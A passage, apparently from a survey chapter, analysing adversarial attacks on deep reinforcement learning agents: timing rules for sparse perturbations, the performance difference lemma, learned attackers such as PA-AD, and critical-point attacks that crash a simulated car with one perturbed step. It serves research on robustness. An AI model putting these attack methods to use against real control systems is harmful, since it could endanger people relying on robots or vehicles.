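| Schedule | Frames perturbed | New perturbations computed | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | All | One per frame | Strong |
| Every tenth frame, the rest left alone | About 125 per episode | One per ten frames | Weak |
| A new perturbation every tenth frame, reused until the next | All | One per ten frames | As strong as the first schedule |
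| Only frames whose estimated value is above 1.4 | About 120 per episode | One per perturbed frame | Strong |

The second and third schedules require the same number of gradient computations, but only the third does much damage. A perturbation computed for one frame of Pong evidently still works several frames later, when the ball and paddles have moved a little. Reusing it saves computation, but the attack isn't sparse, because the agent still receives an altered image at every step, an attack rate of 100%.

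Perturbing fewer frames keeps an attack effective only if the attacker chooses the frames well. Perturbing every tenth frame, for example, had little effect. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, leaves out this condition when it credits Kos and Song with showing that less frequent injections reduce the effort an attack takes while keeping it effective.

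### Waiting until the agent expects to score

In the fourth schedule, the attacker runs the agent's own critic on each unaltered frame and injects a perturbation only if the estimated value is above 1.4. Kos and Song reasoned that an attacker should attack when the agent is close to a reward. Pong gives a reward of 1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost, so a value of 1.4 means that the critic estimates the agent's future gains, after discounting, will exceed its losses by 1.4 points.

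The comparison with the blind schedule is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the number of injections is nearly the same. About 120 well-chosen injections per episode were very effective, while 125 evenly spaced ones achieved little. The damage therefore depends on which frames are perturbed, as well as on how many and by how much.

The injection counts are less informative about the attack rate because episodes can vary in length. A Pong episode ends when one side reaches 21 points, so an agent that loses quickly plays fewer frames. If the blind schedule's 125 injections cover every tenth frame, its episodes last about 1,250 frames. If the value-guided attack shortened episodes to under 1,200 frames, its 120 injections covered more than a tenth of the frames.

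Testing one threshold in one game also can't establish that value is generally a good guide to when to perturb. A high value means that the agent is predicted to do well, possibly because it has already hit a ball that the opponent can't reach. Its next action then hardly matters, so a perturbation would be wasted.

### Retraining, and a map of the agent's choices

Kos and Song also tried to make the agent more resistant by training it further, after normal training, with random noise or FGSM perturbations added to every frame. Once it played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM. If the noise or perturbations used in retraining were strong enough, the agent became resistant, even to FGSM perturbations much larger or smaller than those it had trained on. Retraining on FGSM seemed to work better than retraining on noise, but they called the results preliminary.

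They also warned that a retrained agent might still fail against attacks that search for a perturbation over many steps, the kind that had defeated defensive distillation. But they argued that such attacks would often be too slow to use while an agent is playing.

To see what retraining had changed, Kos and Song mapped the agent's choices around a single frame. They moved the frame by various amounts in two directions in the space of possible images, that of the FGSM perturbation and a random one at right angles to it, and coloured each resulting point by the action the agent took. The map was fragmented, with small patches of different actions next to each other. Several of Pong's six joystick actions have identical effects, so they redrew the map with only three actions (up, down and do nothing), but it was still fragmented. Retraining didn't smooth the map and seemed to fragment it further.

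The method may exaggerate the fragmentation. The A3C agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, so Kos and Song sampled seven actions at each point and plotted the most common one. If a policy gives two actions a probability of 50% each, the most common of seven draws is equally likely to be either, and neighbouring points will often differ in colour even if the probabilities barely change between them. Plotting the most probable action would have avoided this. The maps also cover a single frame, and agents often give several actions similar probabilities when the ball is far away.

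If the maps are nevertheless roughly right, retraining protected the agent against one attack without making its choices more stable in general, so a stronger attack might still find a nearby image on which the agent acts wrongly.

### Timing the attack by the agent's preference

Lin and colleagues stated the attacker's problem as an optimisation over when and how to attack. For an episode of n steps, the attacker solves

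minimise R₁(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, sₙ + bₙδₙ), subject to bₜ = 0 or 1 for every t, and b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ Γ

Here sₜ is the agent's observation at step t, and δₜ is the perturbation available for it. The switch bₜ is 1 if the attacker applies that perturbation and 0 otherwise. Γ is the largest number of steps the attacker may perturb, and R₁ is the expected return from the start of the episode.

This problem is too large to solve directly. An episode of 1,000 steps has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible attack schedules, or about 10³⁰¹, and each perturbation changes what the agent observes later. Lin and colleagues therefore split the problem into two simpler ones and used a rule of thumb to decide when to attack.

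The rule is to attack when the agent strongly prefers one action over another. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the strength of the preference is

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

which is the probability of the agent's favourite action minus that of its least favourite. The attacker perturbs the observation if c is at least β, a threshold set in advance. A lower β gives a higher attack rate. For a DQN, Lin and colleagues first convert the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax, dividing each Q-value by a temperature T, which they set to 1.

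Suppose a DQN can choose among three actions and β is 0.5. If the Q-values are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so c is about 0.07 and the attacker waits. If the Q-values are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, so c is about 0.75 and the attacker perturbs the frame.

In Lin and colleagues' Pong example, c is low at step 25, when the ball is far from the agent's paddle, and a perturbation does the agent no harm. At step 84, c is above the threshold, and a perturbation changes the agent's action from up to down, and the agent eventually misses the ball.

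They computed each perturbation with a version of the Carlini-Wagner method that targets the agent's least preferred action, whereas FGSM as Huang and colleagues applied it only pushes the agent away from its best action. They stopped the optimiser once the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007, or about 1.8 brightness levels, so rounding wouldn't necessarily erase the perturbation.

### How much the 25% figure establishes

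Lin and colleagues tested the attack on A3C and DQN agents in five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. For each agent, they varied β to find the lowest attack rate that reduced the return as much as attacking every step. This rate averaged 25% of steps. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in every game except Pong. Because A3C generally plays Atari games better, Lin and colleagues suggested that stronger agents may be more robust, but a comparison of two algorithms that differ in many other ways is weak evidence for this.

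The result shows that an attacker can do the same damage by perturbing only about a quarter of the steps. It doesn't show how much the timing rule contributes, because Lin and colleagues compared it only with an attack on every step, not with one on a randomly chosen quarter of them. Some games also have a lowest possible score, and once an attack has driven the agent down to it, perturbing more steps can't reduce it further. Kos and Song's comparison of two schedules with nearly equal numbers of injections is better evidence that timing matters, although it covers only Pong.

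The 25% figure also depends on how one counts attacked steps. Lin and colleagues count one attack each time they perturb an observation, which is a stack of four screens, so a 25% attack rate means that a quarter of the agent's inputs are perturbed. If an attacker could only alter new screens as they arrive, altering every fourth one would put an altered screen in every input.

One reason Lin and colleagues gave for attacking rarely is that an attacker who perturbs every frame is more likely to be detected, but they didn't test this against a detector. Attacking fewer frames also doesn't reduce the access an attacker needs. To apply either timing rule, the attacker must read every unaltered frame and run the agent's own network on it, including the many frames the attacker then leaves unperturbed. The later paper *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) objects that most earlier work had assumed white-box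 access and perturbed every pixel of every frame, and it explores attacks on a few pixels in selected frames without access to the policy's internals.

Tekgul and Marchal consider Carlini-Wagner-type attacks too slow to use against an agent in live play, even if the attacker perturbs only some of the frames. A moving robot can't be paused while the attacker computes a perturbation, as an emulator can.

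### Preference is not the same as loss

More fundamentally, c measures how strongly the agent prefers one action, while the attacker wants to know how much return the agent would lose by taking a wrong one. The two often rise and fall together, but the invented Q-values in the table show that they don't always. The second column gives the difference between the highest and lowest Q-value, which is the agent's own estimate of how much return it would lose by taking the worst action.

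| Q-values of three actions | Estimated loss from the worst action | c, with T = 1 | Attack if β = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.07 | No |
| 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 2.0, 2.0, −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.46 | No |
| 20, 19, 18 | 2.0 | 0.58 | Yes |

The worst action is as bad in the third row as in the second, but in the third row two equally good actions share the probability, so c falls below the threshold. This can easily happen in Pong, where several joystick actions do the same thing. The fourth row repeats the first with every Q-value multiplied by ten, as would happen if the game awarded ten times as many points. The situation is the same, but the attacker now attacks. An attacker can adjust β or T to suit each game, but a setting that works in one game can't be relied on in another.

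For policies that output probabilities, c does not estimate loss. A3C may learn to choose one action almost every time even when the alternatives are only slightly worse.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They trained an A3C agent to choose among seven steering positions and attacked it using Lin and colleagues' rule. With that rule, they had to perturb about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode to do as much damage as they did by perturbing a single step chosen by predicting where the car would end up. The steps chosen by Lin and colleagues' rule tended to be on a straight stretch of road, where the agent strongly preferred one action but a single mistake did little harm. Predicting the car's position led Sun and colleagues to attack more often near a corner,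 where the car was unstable and easy to crash.

The rule did better in the ball-and-paddle games Pong and Breakout, where c rose and fell at much the same times as the damage Sun and colleagues predicted. It needed only 6 attacked steps in Pong (9.0% of the steps) and 5 in Breakout (4.5%), so the tests must have covered roughly 70 and 110 steps, much less than a whole game of Pong. These percentages are therefore hard to compare with Lin and colleagues' 25%, but the results suggest that preference is a reasonable guide when an agent is indifferent most of the time and has a clear preference mainly when the ball approaches.

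Sun and colleagues also point out that the rule works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. An agent that outputs a continuous steering angle has no list of probabilities to compare. The rule also gives the attacker no direct control over the number of attacked steps. The original optimisation caps that number at Γ, but a threshold on c doesn't enforce the cap, since the attacker can't know in advance how often the agent will have strong preferences.

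According to *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some later attackers struck when the Q-values differed little, rather than when the agent strongly preferred one action, in order to stay hidden. An agent that switches between two nearly equal actions doesn't look suspicious, but it also loses little by switching. The paper also criticizes the need to set the threshold by hand.

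### Steering an agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' second method, the enchanting attack, aims to bring the agent to a particular state in a set number of steps, H. The attacker chooses this target state, rather than reducing the return in any way possible. They gave the example of making a self-driving car hit a certain obstacle.

The attack repeats four steps:

1. The attacker plans a sequence of H actions that would lead from the current state to the target.
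2. The attacker computes a perturbation that makes the agent take the first action in the plan, again with the Carlini-Wagner method.
3. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state.
4. The attacker makes a new plan from that state, in case the agent took a different action from the one intended.

To plan, the attacker must predict where each sequence of actions would lead. Lin and colleagues trained a separate network that takes the current screen and a list of actions and predicts the resulting screen. The planner samples 2,000 random sequences and ranks them by how close the predicted screen is to the target screen. It keeps the best 400, samples new sequences that resemble them, and repeats the process. The attacker needs knowledge of the agent to compute the perturbations, but not to train the prediction network.

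This attack perturbs every frame until the agent reaches the target, so it is sparse only in that it may cover a short part of an episode. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also criticises how much computation it takes to train the prediction network.

Lin and colleagues chose targets at random to avoid hand-picking easy ones. They let the agent play for a while, saved the state of the game, took H random actions, and used the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved state and tried to steer the agent to the target. They did this from ten different points in an episode, with H ranging from 1 to 120. An attempt counted as a success if the Euclidean distance between the final screen and the target screen was small enough.

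For H below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. If the agents made the usual 15 decisions per second, 40 steps lasted less than three seconds. Sun and colleagues argue that it is hard to predict and control an agent over longer periods, which limits the method.

The success rate should be treated with some caution because similar images can show very different situations. In Pong, moving the ball from just in front of the paddle to just behind it changes only a few pixels, but it means the agent has lost the point. Much of a game's screen also stays the same whatever the agent does, so an unattacked agent might sometimes end up close to the target image by chance. Lin and colleagues give no success rate for unattacked agents, so it is unclear how much of the 70% came from the attack.

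The targets were also states reached by random actions, not states chosen to be harmful. Such states are easy to reach, while few sequences of actions may lead to the state an attacker wants. The attack worked less well in the remaining two games, Seaquest and Chopper Command. Lin and colleagues explain that both games have several enemies that move at random, which made the predicted screens less accurate. An attacker trying to steer a car into an obstacle would face the same difficulty on a road full of other drivers.

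## Why perturbing a few frames can be enough

Kos and Song's well-timed perturbations ruined an agent's play in Pong, while about as many evenly spaced ones had little effect. The performance difference lemma from reinforcement learning theory explains how the choice of frames can matter so much. It splits the return lost to an attack into one term per time step. If a few of those terms are large, an attacker can do most of the damage by perturbing only those steps.

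### The cost of a single wrong action

The action gap is the return an agent loses on average by taking action a once in state s and then following its policy as usual. It equals the state's value minus the action's Q-value:

g(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a)

A gap of 1 means that the wrong action lowers the return by one point on average, including all its later consequences. Papers on training usually give this quantity the opposite sign and call it the advantage. Some also use "action gap" only for the difference between the best and second-best actions. Here, the gap is between the best action and whichever action the agent takes, because an attacker may be able to force one much worse than the second best.

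The gaps between the values of different actions can vary a lot within one game. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) showed this with a network that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantages of the actions. The paper traced which pixels each estimate depended on in the racing game Enduro. The advantages depended strongly on the picture when a car was directly ahead, but hardly at all when no cars were in front, because steering left or right then made practically no difference. In Seaquest, the Q-values of the two best actions differed by only about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15.

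### Adding up the gaps

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the lemma for any two policies. To apply it to an attack, take the agent's own policy as one of them and the behaviour of the agent under attack as the other. For an episode of n steps without discounting, it gives

return lost = E[ g(s₁, a₁) + g(s₂, a₂) + … + g(sₙ, aₙ) ]

where the states and actions are those of the attacked agent, and E is the average over many episodes. With discounting, the gap at each step shrinks by the same factor as a reward at that step.

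Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use a proof that is easy to follow when restated in terms of a series of attackers who stop at different times. The first never attacks, the second stops after step 1, the third stops after step 2, and so on up to step n. The total loss in return between no attack and the full attack equals the sum of the differences in return between neighbouring attackers.

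If one attacker stops after step 9 and another stops after step 10, their episodes are alike until step 10, when the first agent takes its normal action and the second takes the attacked action. After that, both agents follow the policy without interference, so the average difference in return is the average gap at step 10.

A step at which the attacker does nothing adds zero on average. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, Q(s, a) equals V(s) for that action, so the gap is zero. If the agent samples its actions, the gaps average to zero. For example, suppose it takes an action worth 2 with a probability of 80% and an action worth 1 with a probability of 20%. The state's value is 1.8, so the gaps are −0.2 and 0.8, and their weighted average is zero. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), which traces the lemma to work by Howard in 1960, writes it so that every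 term contains the difference between the two policies' action probabilities. A term is therefore zero wherever the policies agree.

The return lost to an attack is therefore the expected sum of the action gaps at the perturbed steps.

This holds if the agent's policy is memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current state, and if that state includes all of the policy's input. For an Atari agent, the state must include the last four genuine frames. A step then counts as perturbed when any frame in the stack is altered, even if the newest frame is clean. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) relies on the same condition when it applies the lemma to policies that react only to an observation.

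The lemma holds even if the attacker has memory, for example to track its remaining budget, because the proof depends only on how the agent behaves after the attack stops. It also holds for perturbations of any size, because a perturbation affects the sum only through the action it causes.

### An episode of 100 steps

Suppose an episode has 95 ordinary steps, where the wrong action lowers the return by 0.01, and five critical steps, where it lowers the return by 1. Assume also that every perturbation causes the wrong action, and that the attack doesn't change these amounts.

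| Steps perturbed | Expected return lost | Share of the full loss |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5.95 | 100% |
| The five critical steps | 5.00 | 84% |
| 25 random steps | 1.49 | 25% |
| Five random steps | 0.30 | 5% |

Five well-chosen steps do about 17 times as much damage as five random ones. Five random steps do 0.30 damage on average, but 77% of the time they include no critical step and do only 0.05. An attacker choosing at random would have to perturb 84 steps to match the damage from the five critical ones.

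Rough knowledge of the critical steps is nearly as useful as exact knowledge. An attacker who can narrow them down to 20 candidates can perturb all 20 and cause a loss of 5.15. Perturbing a step that isn't critical raises the attack rate only slightly, while missing a critical one reduces the damage by a full point.

The assumption that the pattern stays the same is the least realistic part of the example. The lemma counts gaps in the states that the attacked agent visits, which may differ from those it would visit without the attack. Kakade and Langford warn that advantages may be small on average in the states one policy visits but large in the states another visits.

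Two perturbations can therefore do far more damage together than separately. If a self-driving car is in the middle of its lane, one wrong turn of the wheel lowers the return by only 0.01, because the policy steers back. But if the attacker also perturbs the next observation, when the car is near the edge of the road, the car crashes and the return drops by another 10. The two perturbations lower the return by 10.01 in total, even though an undisturbed drive might contain no step with a gap above 0.01. An attacker who only looks for large gaps along the agent's usual path would miss this opportunity.

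An attacker may have to perturb more frames when the agent can keep playing after a mistake. If a crash ends the episode, further perturbations add no damage. But in Pong, play resumes after every point, so an attacker who wants the agent to lose 21 to 0 has to cause about 21 separate misses.

### How uneven the gaps are in practice

Research on explaining policies has found evidence that many decisions hardly matter. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) asked how many of a policy's decisions they could replace with a simple default action, such as repeating the previous action. They tested policies for small grid worlds, several Atari games and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

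To find the decisions that mattered, they ran each policy many times with the default action in randomly chosen states, and recorded whether each run succeeded. They then ranked the states with formulas from software debugging, which compare how often a line of code runs in failed and successful tests. Policies that kept their own decisions only in the top-ranked states often performed about as well as the originals, even when they took the default action in 90% of states. In CartPole, the most important decisions came when the pole was close to falling, although it was usually near the centre. Ranking states by how often the policy visited them worked poorly.

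The result fits the pattern in the example, but it probably understates what an attacker could do. The test repeats the previous action, which is often sensible, whereas an attacker would look for the worst action available. A car on a straight road can safely keep its wheel still for a second, so that step would count as unimportant in this test, even though a sharp turn at the same moment could be disastrous. Also, 90% of states is not the same as 90% of time steps, because an agent visits some states much more often than others.

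Lin and colleagues also argued for attacking rarely because many tasks give rewards only occasionally. But rare rewards don't necessarily mean few critical steps. For example, an agent might have to enter 100 digits in the right order to earn a single reward at the end, with no chance to correct a mistake. A wrong digit at any step loses the whole reward, so the attacker needs to perturb only one step and can choose it at random. A sparse attack can therefore work either because a few steps matter much more than the rest and the attacker can find them, or because the agent can't recover from a mistake at any step.

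### How one altered frame affects later behaviour

The action gap includes all the later consequences of a wrong action, so it can be large even if the immediate loss is small. In Pong, for example, moving the paddle the wrong way has no immediate penalty, but the agent loses the point if the ball later passes it. Even if the agent sees clean frames again before then, it may not have enough time to move the paddle back.

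The altered frame may also stay in the agent's input, as it does in an Atari agent's stack. Some agents instead have a recurrent memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at each step and carries forward to the next. An altered frame can affect that list indefinitely, so looking at the frames no longer separates perturbed steps from clean ones. The lemma still applies if the state includes the memory, but the harm attributed to a perturbation must then include the effect of the corrupted memory as well as that of a wrong action.

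Many systems also act several times on each observation, as Atari agents do when they repeat an action. Some robots plan a series of movements, called an action chunk, from one observation and carry them out before planning again. OpenVLA-OFT, the robot-control model that Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked in *Beyond Patch Removal*, plans eight movements at a time and makes 20 per second, so each plan covers 0.4 seconds. If the camera takes one picture per movement and the policy reads only the first of every eight, an attacker who knows the timing can affect every movement by altering 12.5% of the pictures.

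Finally, a wrong action can lead the agent into unfamiliar states, where it makes mistakes without further interference, so an attacker may only need to cause the first one. Ross and colleagues analysed this problem, called compounding error, in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert. Suppose the policy errs with probability 0.001 per step in the states the expert visits, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If errors had no lasting effect, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes per episode on average. But after the first mistake, it may reach states the expert never demonstrated and get every remaining step wrong. For an error rate ε and T steps, this raises the bound on the average number of mistakes from Tε to T²ε, which is 10 per episode in this example.

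Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches, and those answers are added to the training data. Agents trained by reinforcement learning already train on the states their own mistakes lead to, so compounding error should affect them less, but they don't necessarily cope well with unfamiliar states.

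Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested DQN agents on Amidar, a game where the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. Filling in one line segment before the game began cut an agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left less of the level to complete. An attacker couldn't create that starting position by changing the agent's actions. But Witty and colleagues also proposed a test much closer to an attack, in which the agent plays normally, takes a few random actions and then returns to its own policy.

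The gap already includes these later effects, because V and Q both assume that the agent continues with its actual policy, including any errors that policy makes in unfamiliar states. Whether a step is critical therefore depends on the policy as well as the task. The same wrong turn can have a gap of 10 for a policy that can't recover from it and 0.1 for one that can.

### Changing an action and changing the outcome

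A perturbation can change the agent's action without affecting the outcome. The new action may have the same effect as the old one, or the agent may recover before the mistake matters. If the policy isn't optimal, the new action may be better, which makes the gap negative. The share of actions an attack changes is therefore a poor measure of its damage.

The size of an action error also doesn't reliably predict whether an agent will recover. In simulated robots, Wu and colleagues found that agents recovered much more often from random action errors than from equally large errors caused by an attack.

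In an emulator, researchers can measure the gap directly by saving the game, forcing a particular action, letting the agent play on, and comparing its return with that of an undisturbed run from the same point. If the agent or the game is random, they need to repeat this many times and average the differences. The gap reflects only what the reward measures. If a robot earns a reward for delivering a cup and no penalty for scratching the table, an attack that only makes it scratch the table has a gap of zero.

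### When a sparse attack should fail

A sparse attack should do little damage if the gaps are small everywhere, including in any states an attacker could steer the agent into. If the 5.95 points in the example were spread evenly over the 100 steps, each step would have a gap of 0.0595, and perturbing any five would lose the agent about 0.30 points. Choosing which steps to attack would then give no advantage, and the damage would be proportional to the attack rate.

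Quick recovery also limits the damage. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent always returns to its normal course within five steps of a mistake. Each mistake then reduces the total reward by at most 5, so five perturbations in a 1,000-step episode reduce it by at most 25. Ross and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that errors stop compounding if the policy can recover within a few steps. But quick recovery gives little protection if a mistake can do serious harm within those few steps, as when a car hits a pedestrian. It also helps less near a deadline, when even a short delay can cause the task to fail.

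An attacker who can't tell which steps are critical has to guess. Pouget and colleagues consider an exact ranking of decisions intractable for all but very simple policies, but their approximate ranking needed only the results of many trial runs. An attacker can collect such results from a copy of a game, but much less easily from a robot in someone else's factory. Even a good ranking is of little use if the attacker can't recognise a critical state in time to perturb the observation.

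The perturbation may also be too weak to change the action at critical steps. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a large action gap makes a wrong choice more harmful but also less likely, because estimation errors are less likely to reverse the actions' ranking. The same can apply to attacks. Suppose a DQN's estimates are accurate and the attacker can shift the difference between two Q-values by at most 0.5. In the example, the attacker could then change the action at all 95 ordinary steps but at none of the critical ones, and perturbing every step would reduce the return by only 0.95.

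A strong preference for one action did little to protect the Atari agents. The timed attack of Lin and colleagues worked even though it targeted the inputs on which an agent had such a preference. Tiny changes to the pixels can sharply change a network's estimates, so an attacker may not need a large perturbation to reverse an agent's preference between two actions, even when the gap between them is large.

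## 2019 to 2026: attackers that learn when and how to perturb

The timing rules of 2017 relied on numbers from the agent's own network, such as how strongly it preferred one action. But an attacker needs to know how much return the agent will lose, which depends on what happens later and on whether the attacker will strike again. From 2019 onwards, researchers treated the choice of when and how to perturb as an optimisation problem. Some trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, while others looked for the smallest number of frames or pixels that would still ruin an episode.

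### The attacker's problem as reinforcement learning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards R, a discount factor γ, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) for each state, containing every observation the attacker may show the agent in place of s. With an L∞ budget of ε, B(s) contains all images within ε of the true one. As in the attacks described so far, the environment's next state depends on the true state, not on the observation the agent is shown.

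This differs from a robust Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the true state and the transition probabilities vary, for example because a robot's arm is heavier than expected. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two, because researchers call both "robust reinforcement learning".

Suppose that the agent's policy π stays fixed, as it usually does after training. Let W(s) be the return the agent can expect from state s onward under the worst possible attacker. Zhang and colleagues show that

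W(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ W(s′) ]

The term in brackets is the reward for this step plus the discounted worst-case return from the next state. The two sums average this total over the actions the agent might take on seeing s̃ and the states that might follow. The attacker chooses the s̃ that makes this average lowest.

The equation for an optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning has the same form, with a maximum over actions instead of a minimum over observations. To the attacker, the fixed agent is part of the environment. The attacker sees s, its "action" is the observation s̃, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Any reinforcement learning algorithm that can handle such actions can therefore train the attacker. Zhang and colleagues also prove that applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any starting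 guess converges on W. This method solves small problems exactly, but a video game has too many screens, so the attacker has to approximate W with a neural network.

The simpler methods leave out part of this equation. FGSM makes the agent's preferred action less likely without using W(s′). The action gap includes later consequences, but only those that would follow without further attacks. An attacker guided by W would find the two wrong turns that crash the car in the earlier example, while one guided by the agent's critic might not, because the critic estimates returns without an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that using the agent's critic to compute perturbations is often suboptimal or impractical.

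Their definition limits how far each observation may move, but not how many the attacker may alter. A cap is easy to add if the attacker keeps count. Let W(s, k) be the worst-case return when k perturbations remain. At each step, the attacker compares two averages:

- If it leaves the frame alone, the agent acts on s, and the attacker faces W(s′, k) next.
- If it perturbs the frame, the agent acts on the worst s̃ in B(s), and the attacker faces W(s′, k − 1) next.

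The attacker should perturb only if the second average is lower, meaning the damage done now outweighs the benefit of saving the perturbation for later. In principle, this solves the problem of when to use a capped number of perturbations, which Lin and colleagues stated but then replaced with a threshold on the agent's preference.

### No policy is best in every state

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when each policy is judged against its own worst attacker. They considered stationary policies, which depend only on the current observation and follow the same rule at every step. Under attack, there may be no such policy that is best in every state, and a policy that chooses actions at random may do better than any deterministic one.

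A simpler example than theirs shows why. Suppose an episode lasts one step and starts in state X or state Y. Going left earns 1 in X and 0 in Y, and going right earns 0 in X and 1 in Y. The attacker can make either state look like the other. Always going left guarantees 1 in X, and always going right guarantees 1 in Y, but no policy can guarantee 1 in both, so no policy is best in both states.

Tossing a coin guarantees an average reward of 0.5 in each state. No deterministic policy can match that in both states, because a policy that trusts its observation gets 0 in each when the attacker swaps the observations. In Zhang and colleagues' own three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns nothing under attack, while a random policy still earns a reward.

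The result depends on defining an optimal policy as one that is best from every state. A designer who knows how often episodes start in each state can instead compare policies by their average return. If X and Y are equally likely, the coin toss and the two constant policies all guarantee an average of 0.5. But the choice of policy then depends on which states the designer cares about most, and there is no single best policy to aim for when training an agent against such attackers. The theorem also leaves open whether an agent with memory could do better.

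### What the learned attackers cost to train

In principle, an attacker can be trained with the reward reversed without access to the agent's parameters, because it only has to alter observations and see the results. Russo and Proutiere searched for the best attack in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019), which Sun and colleagues cite as a demonstration of black-box attacks.

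*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* introduced an attacker, called SA-RL in later work, that learns to output the perturbation itself. To make the agent more robust, the method trains the agent and attacker in alternation.

SA-RL has to learn how to change every number in the observation. That is feasible for a simulated robot that reads a short list of joint angles, but the stacked screens of an Atari game contain 28,224 numbers. PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director), from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), splits the task between a director and an actor. The director learns how to shift the agent's action probabilities, so it only has to choose about as many numbers as the game has actions. The actor then computes a change to the image that produces this shift, which takes no further learning but requires the agent's gradients.

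The paper reports tests on DQN agents and on agents trained with A2C, a relative of A3C. With the same training algorithm and number of steps, SA-RL failed to find a good attack in the Atari games tested, while PA-AD found attacks that made some agents fail completely. Agents that had withstood simpler attacks failed against PA-AD at the same budget. The comparison with SA-RL is good evidence that PA-AD needs less experience, but it doesn't show that PA-AD needs less computation, because the actor does extra computation at every step. SA-RL might also have succeeded with longer training.

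Both attackers gain their advantage by choosing which mistake to cause. They perturb every frame, so their results alone don't show how few mistakes an attack needs to cause.

### Searching for the few steps that matter

Sun and colleagues looked for the smallest number of steps with two methods. Their critical-point attack, which needed a single step to crash a simulated racing car, looks ahead in four stages:

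1. The attacker trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. At each step, it predicts where the agent will be M steps later if left alone.
3. It repeats the prediction for every sequence of wrong actions it could force over the next N steps.
4. If the worst outcome differs from the undisturbed one by more than a threshold Δ, it carries out that sequence. Otherwise it waits a step and starts again.

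The attacker measures outcomes with a hand-written danger function T. For the car, T is the distance from the centre of the road. For Pong and Breakout, it is the distance between ball and paddle, multiplied by the probability that the ball is about to pass. The attacker compares |T(attacked) − T(undisturbed)| with Δ. Because the absolute value doesn't distinguish an increase in danger from a decrease, the attacker could also select an attack that steers a drifting car back to the centre.

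For the car, Sun and colleagues set N to 1 and M to 3 and tried 200 steering angles at each step. When they checked the predictions in the simulator, they identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. Trying every sequence is practical only for very short attacks, because two steps would give 40,000 combinations of steering angles. The prediction network also needed about 20 million frames, which they collected while the agent was training, and few outside attackers would have that access.

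Their antagonist attack replaces the prediction and the danger function with a second learned policy, which maps the current state to a number between 0 and 1 and a target action. If the number exceeds 0.5 and the attacker has perturbations left, the attack makes the agent take the target action. The antagonist trains on the agent's reward with the sign reversed, as in the equation above. But as Sun and colleagues describe it, the antagonist's input doesn't include the number of perturbations left, so it can't be more selective with its last perturbation than with its first.

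They report the following numbers of perturbed steps for a large drop in reward:

| Task | Lin and colleagues' timing rule | Critical-point attack | Antagonist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS (car racing) | About 80 | 1 | – |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | – | – | 1 |
| InvertedPendulum (balancing a pole) | – | – | 2 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | – | – | 3 |
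| HalfCheetah (running robot) | – | – | 5 |

Differences in how the robots' episodes end probably explain part of the variation. Hopper and the pole fall over easily, and a fall ends the episode. HalfCheetah can usually keep going after a stumble, so the antagonist had to cause several mistakes.

The antagonist's three steps in Pong and Breakout cover one life, not a whole game. In Pong, one life presumably means one rally, so an attacker would need about 63 perturbed steps to make an agent lose 21 to 0. The counts also don't measure how visible the perturbations were. Sun and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner method, which can force almost any action, and gave no limit on the size of the change. The most striking result in the table, the car's, doesn't involve images, because that agent's input was sensor data such as speed and road position.

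Training the antagonists was easy in simulation but would be harder on a real robot. Each robot antagonist trained for 8 million frames, or about nine hours of movement at the 4 milliseconds per step that Sun and colleagues give. An attacker who trained on a real robot would have to make it fail repeatedly during those hours.

### A few pixels in a few frames

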